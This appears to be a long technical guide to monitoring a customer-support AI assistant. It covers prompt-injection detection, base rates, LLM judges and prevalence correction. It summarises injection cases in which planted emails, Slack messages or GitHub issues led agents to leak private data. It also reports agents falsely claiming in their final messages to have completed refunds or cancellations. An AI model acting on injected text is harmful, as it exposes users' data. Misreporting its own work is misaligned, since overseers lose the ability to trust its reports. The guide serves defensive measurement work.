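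A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore probably too optimistic if the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. Fomin's 8-point gap applies to particular probes and datasets, so subtracting 8 points from the vendor's figure would not give a reliable estimate. Two released detectors that Fomin also tested failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while Deepset's detector caught over 99.9% of the injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A buyer should ask which datasets the vendor trained on and measure false alarms on its own traffic. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate if 0.1% of conversations contain an attack.

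Leaving out a dataset also doesn't simulate an attacker who studies the detector and adapts. Liu and Fomin both used fixed attacks, so their detection rates would probably be lower against such an attacker.

### LLM classifiers

A team can also ask a general-purpose model about the text, for example whether a tool's output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. Liu asked two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters this question and gave them the user's request. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent environments, fewer than the best trained classifiers. One model caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. The misses may be because Liu asked about unrequested actions, but Liu did not test any other wording.

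Fomin tried several with Llama 3.1 8B and found large differences.

| Instruction to the model | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The "security analyst" version flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so it would be useless for an assistant that reads email. A fifth version asked the model to reason step by step, and its answers to malicious inputs ended before it reached a verdict. These models are small, and a current large one may well do better. But a team can change the number of attacks it counts severalfold by rewording the question it asks the model.

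Cost is the other limitation. At one second per check, the support assistant's 2,000,000 monthly tool calls would need about 556 hours of checking.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the support team has a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 contain an attempt, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so precision is about 8%. In general, with prevalence p,

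precision = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

Researchers in intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs, knew long before LLMs that most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flags every affected record and one in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be, and expected staff to start ignoring its alarms.

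The same is true of the support assistant.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

When attacks are rare, catching every one barely improves precision (the share of flags that are correct), but cutting false alarms tenfold can raise it to almost half. Shire and Kim calculated how precision changes with the frequency of attacks for two classifiers they had trained. It was 89.3% and 81.3% when one input in ten was an attack, and 7.0% and 3.8% when one in 1,000 was.

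The trend in flags is perhaps even more misleading than the total. If attempts double to 2,000, the first detector in the table raises 11,780 flags instead of 10,890, an increase of only 8%. If attempts stay the same but specificity falls from 99% to 98.8%, perhaps because customers have started asking about a new product, flags rise by 18%, which would look like a larger increase in attacks than the real doubling.

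A specificity of 99% per message is much worse than 99% per conversation. If each conversation has ten messages and errors are independent, a detector with 99% specificity per message would wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless conversations, or about 95,500 a month. Errors probably cluster, so the real number would be lower. Still, a vendor's specificity is hard to interpret until the buyer knows whether the vendor counted messages or conversations.

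### Cascades

A cascade makes a slow check practical by running it only on conversations that a fast filter has flagged. Suppose the support team's filter has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It flags 950 real attempts and 19,980 harmless conversations. At one second each, an LLM classifier can check these in under six hours, compared with 278 hours for all 1,000,000 conversations. If the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the flagged conversations, it keeps 855 real attempts and about 200 harmless conversations, raising precision to 81%.

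This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Both stages may well flag a harmless email that resembles an injection. If the second stage wrongly flags 10% of the filter's false alarms instead of 1%, precision drops to 30%. The cascade also loses attacks at each stage. The filter has already discarded 50 real attempts, and improving the LLM classifier can't recover them. To find such attempts, the team can also send a random sample of discarded conversations to the second stage.

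*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear probes as the first stage of detection. These probes add little computation because they reuse work the agent's model has already done, but the team needs access to the model's internals. Kale and Vishwanath tested six open models in AgentDojo and found that the usual evaluation was far too easy. In applications that also appeared in training, a baseline that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of at least 0.96.

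They then removed the injection from each attacked conversation and tested the probes at the same point in the clean version. The standard probes still flagged a median of 80% of these clean cases. Retraining the probes with clean versions and with harmless notices formatted like attacks reduced that figure to 17%.

At the default threshold, this retraining cut the number of second checks per million tool outputs from 315,000 to 74,000, and the time they take from about 88 hours to 21. Kale and Vishwanath projected these figures by assuming that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, which they describe as close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. In applications that were not in the training data, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms, but how many attacks they caught depended on the model and the threshold.

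### Signals of success

An injection that reaches the model often fails. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs with one attack template, agents carried out the attacker's task between 9% and 30% of the time, depending on the model. Counting every detected injection as a success would therefore have overstated successes by a factor of three to eleven, even with a perfect detector. To count successes, the team has to check the trace to see what the application did.

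One signal of an attack is a tool call the user did not ask for. If a customer asks whether the courier has replied, the assistant needs to read an email but not send one. The team can list the tools that each kind of request normally requires, or give an LLM classifier the request and the call and ask whether they match. Checking for unrequested calls misses attacks that misuse a tool the user did ask for, such as by changing the recipient of an email the customer wanted to send, and it also flags ordinary errors.

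The source of the call's arguments can help tell an attack from an error. If the recipient's address appears in the courier's email but not in the customer's message, the customer's account or the system instructions, it probably came from the email. An assistant that had confused two customers would more likely have used an address from the company's records.

Another signal is data going to a new destination. Kale and Vishwanath cite a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot sent internal data to an attacker after one malicious email arrived, although the user had clicked on nothing. A monitor could compare each recipient and web domain with those the company and the customer have used before. Some new destinations are harmless, such as a customer's accountant, so a person may need to check them.

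Data can leak through links and public posts as well as outgoing email. In another case they cite, a message in a public Slack channel made Slack AI leak private content through a link it displayed to the user. In a third, text in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish private data in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The monitor therefore has to check links in replies and anything the agent publishes. Sobolik also recommends scanning outputs for personal data such as email addresses. A support assistant often quotes customers' own addresses, so its scanner should flag only addresses that don't belong to the customer in the conversation.

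The clearest signal is a planted marker, often called a canary, which is a long random string that has no legitimate reason to appear in an output. The team might put one in the system instructions and a different one in a fake customer record, so that a marker in a reply or an outgoing email shows that something has leaked and where it came from. Chance matches are practically impossible, but leaks can easily go undetected because the attacker may take a different record, or have the model translate or encode what it copies. The number of sightings is therefore a minimum count of leaks, and the team still has to establish whether an attack or an error caused each one.

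Successes are rarer than attempts, so the base-rate problem is worse for detecting them. Suppose an LLM classifier looks for unrequested emails with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and the month has 1,000,000 conversations and 50 successes. If the classifier checks every conversation, it finds 45 of the successes and raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 4%. If every success involved an outgoing email, and the assistant sent email in only 20,000 conversations, the team can check just those. The classifier then finds the same 45 successes with about 20 false alarms, and precision rises to 69%. Filtering first on a fact in the trace takes almost no work and helps more than most improvements to the classifier.

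### Grouping attempts into campaigns

Even a correct list of attempts can be a poor guide to how many people are attacking the application, because one person may try 50 wordings in an afternoon and an automated scanner can try hundreds. Maiorano's scanner had a fixed set of 17 LLM probes (attack templates and similar requests). In one run against an undefended test application, it produced 40 findings because it sent probes to several addresses and followed up on some of them. If the support team ran a scanner like this every night and recorded its findings in the attack log, the log would gain 1,200 entries a month, more than the 1,000 attempts in the running example.

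Defences can also distort such counts. In Maiorano's tests, a limit on requests per second removed all nine findings of leaked sensitive data because it stopped a sequence of requests before the step that would have caused the leak. The application was no better at protecting the data from a slower attacker.

Suppose the month's 1,000 attempts came from the following sources.

| Source | Attempts | User accounts | Campaigns |
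|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own tests | 250 | 2 | – |
| A security researcher's scanner | 150 | 1 | – |
| One prompt copied from a web forum | 120 | 26 | 1 |
| Other users | 80 | 11 | 11 |
| One mass mailing of planted emails | 400 | – | 1 |

Without the tests and the researcher's scan, 600 attempts remain, from 13 campaigns. A campaign is a group of attempts that appear to share an author or a source text. The number of attempts measures how much hostile text the application had to handle, but the team has to understand closer to 13 separate threats.

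The team should mark its own tests when it sends them, including the known attacks it reruns after each upgrade, because they are hard to recognise later. It can use a dedicated account or a field in the trace. It can also label researchers who have registered with the company, but unregistered researchers look the same as other attackers. Successful attacks by registered researchers should stay in the records, because they show which attacks work, but in a separate column.

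Analysts can group the remaining attempts into campaigns when they share an account, a sender, nearly identical text, or the address where the attacker wants data sent. The address is often the most useful clue, because an attacker can easily reword a message but still needs somewhere to receive the data. Closing a campaign after a set period without activity, such as 14 days, keeps unrelated attempts from accumulating in it.

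Every grouping rule makes mistakes. Matching by text merges the 26 forum users into one campaign, although they may never have met. It can also split one attacker into many, because the attacker can use a language model to paraphrase the same attack repeatedly. Matching by network address merges everyone in the same office. The team should therefore publish the rule with the count and keep the ungrouped attempts, so that it can apply a new rule to earlier months' data.

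Grouping emails into campaigns also changes how to interpret a success rate. If all 50 successes came from the mass mailing, then 12.5% of its 400 emails succeeded, but only one of the 13 campaigns did. Blocking that campaign would have prevented every success that month. The 50 successes are also much weaker evidence about next month than 50 unrelated ones would be, because next month's total depends largely on whether one sender comes back.

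## Detecting errors and harmful outputs

Errors usually leave nothing suspicious to search for, unlike attacks, which often leave hostile text in the prompt. If the support assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle, the sentence looks equally plausible whether the real limit is 60 days or 14. A detector can find the mistake only by comparing the reply with another source, such as the refund policy, the order database or the customer's earlier messages.

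| Instrument | What it compares | Can find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assertion | Two recorded values | A quoted total that differs from the cart | Anything without a rule |
| Source check | Each claim with the retrieved text | An invented refund period | A faithful quotation from an outdated policy |
| Content-safety classifier | A reply with learned types of harmful text | Abuse, or encouragement of self-harm | A polite reply that cancels the wrong order |
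| LLM judge | A reply or a whole trace with a rubric | Legal advice that the company forbids | Evidence missing from the text it receives |
| Human review | A whole trace with knowledge of the business | Problems nobody anticipated | Errors in the conversations nobody reads |
| Outcome signals | A reply with what happens next | An answer the customer corrects | An error the customer never discovers |

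### Hard assertions

A hard assertion is a condition that ordinary code can check exactly. For example, to check a quoted total, a program extracts the amount from the reply, uses the trace to find what was in the cart at that moment, adds up the prices and raises an alarm if the two amounts differ. The support team could also assert that every refund equals the authorised amount.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where a script handled each request correctly, then inserted one fault at a time so that the correct label for each of the 400 test runs was known. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds of the wrong amount and refunds without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It missed every fault of the other two types. In one, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of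 reading the refund policy. In the other, the reply contained an invented promise, and no rule examined the reply's wording.

Stricter rules can create false alarms. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required certain tools in a certain order. It caught all 50 cases of the wrong lookup, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 LLM-driven runs that had passed the original rules. Some of the 27 may have been real mistakes, but an agent can also reach the right result by an unexpected route. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. The benchmarks' official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A team that counted every failed rule as an error would therefore overstate its error rate.

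The most useful assertion may be one that checks whether an action the assistant says it completed actually happened. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36%) the agent claimed success in its last message. For the support assistant, a program could look for claims such as "I've refunded your order" and search the payment system for a matching refund. Finding the claim may take a language model, because the assistant can word it in many ways, but code can check for the refund.

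### Checking claims against their sources

When an assistant answers from retrieved documents, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a detector can check whether the documents support the answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes the first step, splitting the answer into self-contained claims. For example, if a customer asks about returning a kettle, the answer "You have 60 days, and it's free" becomes "customers can return the kettle within 60 days" and "returning the kettle is free". The detector then searches the retrieved text for each claim and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent. Labeling each claim separately shows a reviewer which sentence to check.

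These detectors still raise many false alarms. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), one detector found 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. An earlier step that selected answers for checking missed 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination. Both results come from a single benchmark, and the 86% and 40% figures exclude 1,005 claims that the researchers could not match to the human annotations.

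Two methods can also agree often without measuring the same thing. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based grounding check with an LLM judge on 1,917 agent runs, and the two gave the same verdict 77.6% of the time. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. Two detectors that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, because both would reject most answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.09.

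A source check doesn't test whether the source is right. If the support assistant retrieves last year's refund policy and quotes it accurately, every claim passes. The check also misses omissions, such as when the assistant correctly states the 14-day limit but leaves out the exception for sale items.

### Content-safety classifiers

A content-safety classifier is a model trained to score text for categories such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a separate threshold for each. It should score the customer's message and the assistant's reply separately, because an insult from an angry customer is not a harmful output. Including the customer's message as context when scoring the reply can still help, since a reply such as "yes, that would work" is dangerous only after certain questions.

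These classifiers suit harms that are recognisable from the wording, but they are a poor way to check the support assistant's other safety rules. A postal address looks harmless, but sending it may breach privacy, depending on whose address it is and who receives it. A general classifier also has no category for a company's own ban on legal advice. These classifiers are also likely to wrongly flag legitimate complaints, such as a description of a burn from a faulty kettle.

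### LLM judges

To use an LLM judge, a team chooses the text the judge will receive, writes a rubric of questions or categories, and asks the judge for a reason and a verdict. Each of these choices limits which errors and harmful outputs the judge can detect.

Mohammadi demonstrated this with a 14-billion-parameter model that received only the customer's request and the final reply. Depending on the fault type, it flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. This looks like partial success, but the judge had received exactly the same text as for the correct versions of those runs, and it flagged them equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting one rate from the other:

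paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct versions flagged.

The result for these faults was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model with the same instruction had 99% recall, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so that figure doesn't show that it could tell faulty runs from correct ones.

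Even the better judge rarely checked the agent's reply against the steps it had taken. In one test, the agent followed the procedure but added in its reply that it had cancelled a subscription, although the trace showed no cancellation. The judge reviewed all six steps and passed the run. Mohammadi used four invented sentences of this kind. The judge caught one of them in all eight cases where it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases combined.

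Confident wording also misled the judges in Advani's tests. Advani tested how well five models, with five prompts each, could distinguish false claims of success from real ones. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.83 for a simple classifier trained on words and word pairs. Advani also reports that, when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This second comparison exaggerates the gap because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations but almost half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its conversations could therefore have found only about 21% of the false successes.

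The judge was still weak, since 58% of its flags were correct, compared with roughly 48% for random flagging. However, the models are not current, and the classifier did worse outside the domain it was trained on. Its AUC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A support team would need labelled examples from its own service to train the classifier.

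### Human review and customers' corrections

A human reviewer can read the whole trace and recognise a problem that no rubric covers. It helps if reviewers describe each problem in their own words before they see the detectors' verdicts, because the verdicts could steer their attention.

People also miss errors. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of conversations, but mostly because both found no defects. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator caught a genuine defect that the other missed. A single reviewer's count is therefore better treated as a minimum.

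Customers' reactions to answers provide further evidence. *TRACE* (2026) lists explicit signals of dissatisfaction, such as a thumbs-down or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as repeating a request or correcting the agent. Software can easily count button presses, but implicit signals are much harder to find. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the feedback. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

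A correction also doesn't always mean that the application made an error. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort real feedback and found that 47.9% would apply to every user who asked the same question. The rest included personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions wanting a vegan one. Praise isn't a reliable sign of quality either, since Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users often praised a model for complying with a jailbreak.

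Even so, users' corrections can reveal faults that a judge would miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers and had a model revise them with and without simulated user feedback. They kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. A judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed answer in 80.9% of these cases when a small model had written the revisions, but only 54.6% when a large model had. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, although there the automatic labels of whether an error was fixed agreed poorly with human labels (kappa of 0.24).

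Corrections and complaints won't reveal a false claim of success when it is made. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" has no reason to object until the money doesn't arrive.

### What *Catching One in Five* found

The most detailed evidence on a judge inside a working product comes from Zhang and colleagues at Lumivate, who studied the company's own ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A test program generated the conversations, called rounds, from 34 families of scenarios in English and Mandarin. Most rounds had five to nine customer messages.

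After each round, an LLM judge gave a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, with a reason for each. It could also note a suspected bug. Failed scores went into a ledger of cases for later testing. A separate release gate decided whether the round passed. Human analysts read the full conversations and tool calls, and recorded a "pattern" only when a problem recurred.

In rounds 166 to 196, the analysts found nine patterns, two of which the automated system had caught (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In rounds 166 to 265, they confirmed 23 distinct defects and seven further patterns, but the gate marked no rounds as failed. Its recall was 0 out of 23, with an interval reaching 14%. The two earlier catches probably came from the judge's ledger, because the longer range includes the earlier rounds and the gate failed none of them. Zhang and colleagues,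 however, credit the gate with both catches. The "one in five" in the title refers to a running estimate of about 18% across batches.

A third batch of 160 rounds followed a set of fixes. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer assigned to refute them confirmed 85 and rejected 22. This batch added 14 patterns to the list, for a total of 30. Several were old problems that had returned after a fix, which a release gate should catch.

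### Failing to notice and failing to route

A detector misses an error when nothing in its output refers to the problem. It can also record the problem but fail to route it, so that the record never reaches the right count, person or decision. A team can address missed errors with a better model or more context, and routing failures by changing the categories and connecting the detector's verdict to something that acts on it.

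Zhang and colleagues looked for routing failures in 220 rounds. The judge had written suspected-bug notes on 125 of them, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the state of the cart. The rubric had no category for either, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 as failures of "brand voice". The gate passed all 220 rounds. It did not use the judge's scores or notes, and failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard assertion. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

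The gate's code and logs prove that the route was broken, but how well the judge noticed defects is less clear. The researchers sorted the notes by keyword and don't report how many were correct, or how many of the 23 confirmed defects had a note. The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds, whereas the two annotators together found defects in at most 20% of the 80 rounds they reviewed. If the two sets of rounds were similar, about two-thirds of the rounds with notes contained no defect that either annotator found. Connecting every note directly to the gate could therefore block many good conversations. It would be safer to send the notes to a reviewer first and measure their precision.

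The recall figures need similar caution because the counts are small, a single analyst established the 23 defects, and the company was assessing its own product. The test program also produced proportionally more difficult multi-turn scenarios than usual, so the system might catch a larger share of errors in live traffic. But a gate that doesn't use quality scores would miss the same kinds of problem whatever the mix of customers. Because the gate flagged nothing, no statistical correction could recover the true error rate from its output.

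### Errors that span several turns

Many of the ordering agent's defects were visible only to somebody who compared one part of the conversation with another.

| Error | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | One exchange |
| Invented statistic about orders | One exchange |
| Wrong total | One exchange and the cart |
| Item the customer never requested | The cart before and after several turns |
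| Order placed without clear confirmation | The proposal, the customer's answer and the tool calls |
| Agent remains in hand-over mode after "nevermind" | The whole conversation |

In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may be polite and describe the order accurately, so the judge has to connect the allergy with the milk already in the cart to find the safety problem. In another, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then writes "just confirm my order". A judge that reads only the last exchange cannot tell which order the customer means.

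Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch errors as "medium" for the first two rows of the table and close to none for the last. The ratings are verbal, with no counts, and they combine noticing an error with routing it. The rating for confirmation errors is "very low", even though 105 of the judge's notes were about confirmations or similar safeguards. The pattern is plausible, but the study does not show how much of it comes from the length of the conversation.

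Other multi-turn tests suggest that stronger judges notice more violations but still often fail to label a whole conversation correctly. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated 318 customer-service conversations and made the simulated agent break specific company guidelines. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95%. Yet GPT-5 labelled every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro in 49% to 57%. Small error rates add up over a conversation, so a judge with an independent 95% chance of being right on each turn would get only about 43% of 16-to-17-turn conversations completely right. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers kept violations that another LLM judge had failed to detect.

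Yang and colleagues examined 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70% of them, the model had matched the turn to the wrong guideline. For example, it might judge a reply against the rule for another stage of the call, which the reply happened to satisfy. The ordering agent's judge flagged a problem but put it in the wrong category, whereas GPT-5 missed these violations entirely because it applied the wrong guideline.

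Unwanted side effects seem even harder to detect. Lù and colleagues tested whether judges could tell when web agents had taken unnecessary actions that could cause harm, such as buying extra products. Across four ways of presenting the run to GPT-4o mini, only about 7% of its flags were correct, and it detected between 32% and 76% of the real cases. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so a current one may do better, but a judge that does well on task completion may still be poor at finding side effects.

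Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a record of what changed at each turn, including the cart, the open proposal and any allergy the customer has declared, but they have not tested this. Mohammadi's results suggest that it would help, since a judge that could not detect certain faults caught all of them once it had access to the steps. But those were single, artificial faults. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 inserted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a language model drove the agent and made its own mistakes, a rerun of the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that the rules had marked as faulty, all of them early stops.

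### Designing a rubric

Categories should come from failures in the application's own transcripts. The rubric had no category for 15 of the ordering agent's 30 patterns, which involved tracking the order, safeguards such as confirmation, recovery from a change of plan, or safety. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, describes a practical way to build a list of categories. A language model gave free-form names to the behaviour in the traces, then the researchers merged similar names, and human reviewers cut the list to five main labels and three supplementary ones.

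For the support assistant, part of the resulting rubric might look like this.

| Category | Question | What the judge must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Did the customer clearly agree before the assistant cancelled or sent anything? | The conversation and tool calls |
| Order state | Do statements about the order match its state at that moment? | The order before and after each action |
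| Unsupported promise | Does any promise lack support in a policy or tool result? | The reply, policies and tool results |
| Recovery | After a correction, did the assistant follow the latest request? | The whole conversation |
| Privacy | Did anyone receive another customer's data? | Recipients and account records |
| Tone | Was the wording polite? | The reply |

The team should use an assertion wherever code can answer a question exactly. The judge should answer the remaining questions one at a time, so that a pleasant tone cannot compensate for a missing confirmation. A separate check for invented promises seems especially worthwhile because Mohammadi's judge often approved them, although Mohammadi did not test such a check. The team should also score severity separately, because one category can contain both trivial and serious errors.

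Some new failures will fit none of the categories. *CocoaBench* (2026) let its judge write "OTHER" and a short description, but the judge did so in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified. The list may have been nearly complete, or the judge may have forced unfamiliar failures into existing categories, since its instructions were to include a category even when it matched only partially. People should therefore read some conversations from every category, as well as some that the judge passed. *RankJudge* (2026) prompts a model to find cases outside the existing list and to propose changes only when repeated evidence supports them.

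The team also has to measure whether the judge categorizes faults correctly. Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected 257 of 300 faults but put 74 of them in the wrong category. With errors like these, a dashboard's total could be fairly accurate while engineers who rely on its breakdown work on the wrong problem. To test the whole pipeline, the support team can replay a conversation in which the assistant cancels an order without permission, then check that the judge flags it, that the "confirmation" count rises by one and that the release gate blocks the version responsible.

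## Estimating true rates from imperfect detectors

The support assistant's attack detector flags 10,890 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, or 1.089%, although only 0.1% of conversations contain an attempt. The share flagged (the flag rate) is higher than the prevalence because it adds false alarms to the attacks the detector catches:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

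If 0.1% of traffic is attacks, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity correctly flags 0.09% of traffic and falsely flags 0.999%. If the attacks stopped entirely, the flag rate would only fall from about 1.09% to 1%.

The flag rate can also be too low when events are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the support assistant's detector, false alarms and misses would cancel out only if about 9.1% of conversations contained an attempt.

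Checking more traffic doesn't correct for the detector's errors. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With a million conversations, the usual interval around the flag rate runs from 1.07% to 1.11%, which is narrow but more than ten times too high. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At most true rates, the intervals around its raw results almost never contained the true rate.

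### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

A team that knows its detector's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rearranging this produces the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

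prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the support assistant, this gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

The answer is correct because the example gives the exact specificity. A real team has only an estimate, and a tiny error in that estimate can make the result badly wrong.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated attempts in the month |
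|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.21% | 2,121 |
| 99.0% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 98.9% | −0.01% | −124 |

The estimate depends far less on sensitivity than on specificity. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 0.11%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a small error in specificity shifts the estimate about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same ratio for a related estimator.

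The number of labelled benign conversations needed to measure specificity to within a given margin is roughly

1.96² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ margin².

For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this comes to about 38,000 labeled conversations, and the estimated prevalence could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.21%. A margin of 0.01 points would take 3.8 million, almost four months of the assistant's traffic.

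The interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. Lee and colleagues give a formula that, leaving out small adjustments for small samples, has the margin

1.96 ÷ (Se + Sp − 1) × √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ].

Here f is the flag rate, θ the estimated prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The detector has checked n conversations, and people have labelled m₀ benign conversations and m₁ attacks. With n = 1,000,000, m₀ = 38,000 and m₁ = 100, the margin of error is 0.115 percentage points, and the specificity term accounts for 96% of the variance.

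Nearly all the labelling effort should therefore go into benign conversations. For the running example, minimising the formula gives about 330 benign conversations for every attack. Lee and colleagues also offer a shortcut for dividing the labels, but it uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence and would give only 29 benign conversations for every attack. The shortcut suits judges accurate enough for the flag rate to be close to the prevalence.

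*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has used every day for over a year to estimate the share of views going to forbidden content. A language model labels the samples, and the company normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the support assistant's case, the false-positive rate is 92% of the measured rate, so the team can't report the raw rate, and it can rely on the corrected rate only if it knows the specificity very precisely.

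### Why a detector that flags nothing can't be corrected

The estimator's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags attacks and ordinary conversations at the same rate.

A detector that never flags anything has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its J is 0. Its flag rate is also 0, whether there are no attacks or an attack in every conversation, so the estimator becomes 0 ÷ 0. The release gate in the food-ordering study was such a detector. A detector that flags conversations at random has the same problem, even though its flag rate is above 0.

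*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J, with an interval, before relying on a corrected rate. A low J is a good reason to distrust the corrected rate, but a high J doesn't make it reliable when events are rare. The support assistant's detector has a J of 0.89, but an error of 0.1 points in its specificity still doubles the estimate.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged traffic

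A stratified audit avoids the need to know specificity. The team divides the traffic into flagged and unflagged conversations, draws a random sample from each group, and asks people to label both samples without showing them the detector's verdict. Then

prevalence = share flagged × event rate in the flagged sample + share unflagged × event rate in the unflagged sample.

Suppose reviewers find 83 attempts in 1,000 flagged conversations and none in 4,000 unflagged ones. The estimate is 1.089% × 8.3% + 98.911% × 0% = 0.090%, or 904 attempts. This is fairly close to the true 1,000, but low because the unflagged sample included none of the 100 attempts that the detector missed.

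If a is the true event rate in flagged traffic and b the rate in unflagged traffic, with samples of n₁ and n₀, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[ f² a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − f)² b(1 − b)/n₀ ].

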